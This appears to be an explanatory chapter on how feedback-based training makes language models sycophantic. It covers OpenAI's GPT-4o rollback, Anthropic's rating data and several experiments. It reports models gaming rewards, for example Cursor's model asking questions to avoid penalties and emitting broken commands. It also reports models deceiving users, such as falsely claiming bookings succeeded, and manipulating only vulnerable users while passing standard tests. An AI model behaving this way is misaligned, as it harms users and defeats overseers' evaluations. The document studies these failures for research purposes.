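Annotators' comparisons didn't prevent overoptimisation either. The reward model for user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the one for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, active users engaged 2.9% less. The team now treats disagreement between the two reward models as a warning and aims to keep win rates below 65%.

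They also found that correcting the reward model isn't always enough. When they removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on what users do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in a video recommender, where direct feedback raised watch time by 0.61% and the reward model raised it by 0.54%. Training on direct feedback removes errors in predicting the signal, but it can't fix a signal that rewards the wrong behaviour.

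Cursor's programming assistant, which also learns from live use, shows how such errors arise. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a reward based partly on the edits the model made to users' code. The model could avoid any penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit, so it asked more and more questions and edited less. Meta's heart-trained models had drifted the opposite way and asked too few questions. Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. It also found that the model was producing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded examples with broken commands. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

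## Do ratings reward answers that please users at their own expense?

Meta's extra goodbyes were mostly a nuisance, but a model trained on ratings can also learn habits that harm the users who reward them. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear even when it was inaccurate or against their interests. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

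### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

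OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on May 2 described an update that combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

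A modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.5. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, switching to equal weights cuts the best policy's share of frank answers from 99% to 8%.

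The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from ratings, because OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs reward. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but its account describes no version that removed the thumbs reward and kept everything else. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

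The episode does show how a biased signal can get past a company's checks. Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company decided to launch the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

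OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs, along with side-by-side votes and usage patterns, so thumbs helped both to train the update and to approve it. A model trained to earn thumbs up should earn more of them in a test, whether through better answers or flattery. Side-by-side votes can also favor flattery, because the same kind of user casts them at the same point in a chat. The testers judged by a different standard, and they were the ones who noticed a problem.

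OpenAI later promised that it could block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and try some models with volunteers first.

### What Claude users rated highly

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* provides more direct evidence of what users reward, because it also compared users' ratings of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions with their ratings overall. Of all 563,612 rated interactions, 79.8% received a thumbs up. The monthly share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025.

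In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes a user who suspects a rare disease from generic symptoms. If Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, the conversation carries a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Calling a user's partner "toxic" could distort a value judgement, and writing a message for the user to send word for word could distort an action.

The study also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who reported sending the message. The table shows how the share of thumbs up compared with the overall 79.8%:

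| What was distorted | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Higher | Higher |
| Value judgements | Higher | Much lower |
| Actions | Higher | Much lower |

Users often regretted messages that Claude had written or helped them write. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. This regret explains the low ratings in two of the rows. But people who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Their thumbs up are the hardest to correct, because even a later rating would probably be favourable.

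These ratings come from people who chose to press a button, so they can't show how common such conversations are. Anthropic measured their frequency in a separate sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk to the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to their actions. Between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 carried a mild risk.

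The higher approval could partly reflect which users leave ratings. If 85% of the risky conversations had a thumbs up (an invented figure), the odds of a thumbs up would be 1.4 times the average. Users in those conversations might be no more satisfied than others, but more inclined to record satisfaction than disappointment. Differences between domains are a less likely explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern in every one.

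A more serious limit for predicting the effect of training is that the study compares different conversations, not different answers to the same prompt, so we don't know how users who seek validation would have rated a franker answer. If they give a thumbs up to almost any reply, their ratings have little effect on which policy scores best, but if they do so only when Claude agrees with them, training will favour agreement.

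A second experiment did compare answers to the same prompt, using a preference model (a reward model trained on human preferences) in place of users. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a poor answer could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They kept the 360 most likely to draw such an answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers scored highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies barely changed the share of distorting answers. This suggests that a standard preference model is safer than raw thumbs ratings would be, but doesn't reliably steer a model away from distorting answers.

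Some of the answers that counted as distorting also look reasonable. In one example, a tired user who hadn't eaten and had a report due asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model scored a reply that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes higher than one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. Many people in that position would prefer the first reply and be no worse off.

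### Models that learned whom to mislead

Before either company published its findings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on feedback from users it can manipulate. They used simulated users, played by language models. In each round, the assistant talked to these users, the simulation marked especially good and bad conversations with thumbs, and KTO trained the assistant on the result. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, and about 128,000 opening situations of four types:

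| Situation | What earned a thumbs up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hiding a booking error the user couldn't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after the harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

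Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. The researchers saw similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

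The formula for the best policy helps explain why so few users were enough. It sets the odds between answers separately for each prompt, and here the prompt included the user's background. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and 90% of them give a thumbs up to a harmful answer and 30% to a careful one. Among the other users, 10% give a thumbs up to the harmful answer and 90% to the careful one. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it favors the careful answer, which gets a thumbs up from 89% of all users, compared with 12% for the harmful one. If it can, it favors the harmful answer for vulnerable users, because the other users' ratings don't affect that comparison.

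An assistant that remembers past conversations could have similar clues about its users. Williams and colleagues warn that memory might let people train a model, even by accident, to behave harmfully only with them.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests don't contain the clues that trigger the behaviour. An A/B test that reports only averages could miss it too.

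The researchers tried two countermeasures. Adding conventional safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better but still left problems. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

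These results show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers and give clues about who they are, but not how many real users do so. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated raters and call the risky-choice setting unrealistic. They argue that only a small minority would need to behave this way, which is plausible, but they didn't test this claim on people.

### How people rate agreeable assistants

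Newer experiments use real people. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was left unchanged, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and the versions differed greatly in how often they ended up with the right one.

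In the first study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The table gives each version's accuracy under pressure and how much higher people rated it than the objective one, on a five-point scale:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Unchanged | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
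| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the most accurate version least and trusted it about half a point less than the unchanged version. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the unchanged one, which may already have been as agreeable as people wanted. In tests with two possible answers, where 50% would be neutral, the unchanged version sided with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time.

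With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small increase in ratings from extra flattery. If there is one, training on millions of ratings could still make a model more flattering.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, so their results don't show that people knowingly preferred false answers. The objective version may also have been colder in tone. People seldom enjoy losing confidence in their opinion, even when their argument is weak and the doubt could help them. This happened in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the unchanged version.

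The study found little sign that agreeable assistants left people worse off. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version. In a second study, 198 other people used the assistants to improve two emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably. However, these tasks were short and fairly easy, with little at stake.

The harm is clearer in personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model's competence and integrity more. A thumbs up from them would reward advice that had made reconciliation less likely.

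In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they most wanted to keep using. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice, but a single thumbs rating doesn't separate these judgments.

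### Is it wrong to want warmth?

People may have good reasons to want a kind answer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions about ChatGPT, found that some valued the chatbot's validation as emotional support, while others said they could no longer trust its opinion of their work. Both groups may be right, since comfort can help someone who is grieving but mislead someone who wants an honest review.

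Warmth and agreement also seem to have different effects on trust. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three parts and measures how each relates to trust in a chatbot. Trust correlated positively with excitement (about 0.25), negatively with obsequiousness, or fawning (about −0.3), and hardly at all with uncritical agreement. These correlations make it plausible, but don't prove, that a cheerful assistant could disagree without losing trust. Naveed and Fain couldn't settle the question because their instructions changed tone and agreement together.

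Users often have good reason to like an answer. OpenAI still says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and Bing Copilot's thumbs ratings correlated with task completion across types of work. Ratings are least trustworthy when users can't see a fault, as with the hidden booking error, or don't want to see it, as with a flattering account of a quarrel.

Whether other rewards can limit the bias depends on what they measure. OpenAI's primary reward apparently limited it until the update weakened that reward's influence. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, general safety data didn't limit it because the data taught the model little about the situations in which users rewarded harmful answers.

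*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time on its two measures. Developers have evidently been able to offset any commercial pressure to please users.

### Measuring sycophancy and training against it

The remedy with the best published results is to measure sycophancy separately and penalise it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better:

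| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early tests on live traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. These live results matter because a model can do well on a fixed test without changing much in ordinary use. But if OpenAI used the same grader to reward the model and to measure the improvement, it would have repeated part of its earlier mistake, because training would not remove any kind of sycophancy that the grader overlooks, and the test would not detect it.

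*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection. It accepts that removing blatant flattery is a large improvement, but warns that training against flattery people notice may teach models to flatter in ways people miss. The booking assistant that switched from lying to discouraging the trip is a small example. This risk is a reason to keep changing the tests and to have people read conversations, as OpenAI's testers did.

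A developer who tests for only one sycophantic habit could also miss large differences in others. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of answers, but the strongly sycophantic one accepted the user's framing of a situation in 72%, compared with 59% for the mild one. When users said they liked a piece of work, the unchanged model's praise increased at least as often as that of the sycophantic versions.

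Training data aimed at a known weakness can help too. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It created artificial training examples based on the situations in which this happened. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The models may differ in other ways, so the new examples may not explain the whole improvement.

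OpenAI has since broadened its tests to cover related harms. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, includes simulated long conversations about emotional reliance and mental health. It lists no separate test for sycophancy, although a model that passes a test of emotional reliance could still praise a bad business plan.

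The same report describes a safer way to use feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, gave the prompts to the new models, and had a grader with web access check the answers. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced. Because the grader, not the users, judged whether the answers were true, someone who flagged a correct answer out of annoyance would add a question to the test but wouldn't make a false answer score higher.

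OpenAI has also continued to train on users' preferences. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI trains it on signals such as when users switch models, which responses they prefer and measured correctness. The router doesn't change what the models say, so a bias towards pleasing answers has less effect, though it could still favour the more agreeable model.

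### Would later ratings be better?

In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The simplest way to measure this would be to ask users about an answer days or weeks later. By then, a traveller who had thanked the assistant for a booking would know whether the booking existed. Anthropic's data support asking later about actions and value judgements, since approval was much lower once there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words. Asking later would probably do little to reveal false beliefs, where users' ratings stayed high.

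How much it helps to delay the rating depends on how many users discover the problem. Suppose 85% of users like an answer that confirms their mistaken theory, and 60% like one that corrects it. If the 60% doesn't change, the correction gets the higher approval rate only after about 29% of those who liked the flattering answer change their minds. If only 10% do, the flattering answer still leads by 77% to 60%.

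Delayed ratings would probably also be scarcer than ordinary ones. A developer would have to pick users at random, remind them of the answer and ask them to rate it, because those who return unprompted may be unusually grateful or angry. Even a random sample could miss some of the people an answer harmed most, since they may have stopped using the product.

Measuring whether users come back avoids having to ask them, but people can return to an assistant because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it. The experiment in which 500 people chose between assistants was the last of five studies in a paper that found sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. Someone who turns to a chatbot for that reason would count as a success in a retention figure.

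Training on long-term outcomes could reward slower forms of manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried to optimise conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. Long-term satisfaction may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to release a model than as a training reward, provided developers also check what users have come to believe.
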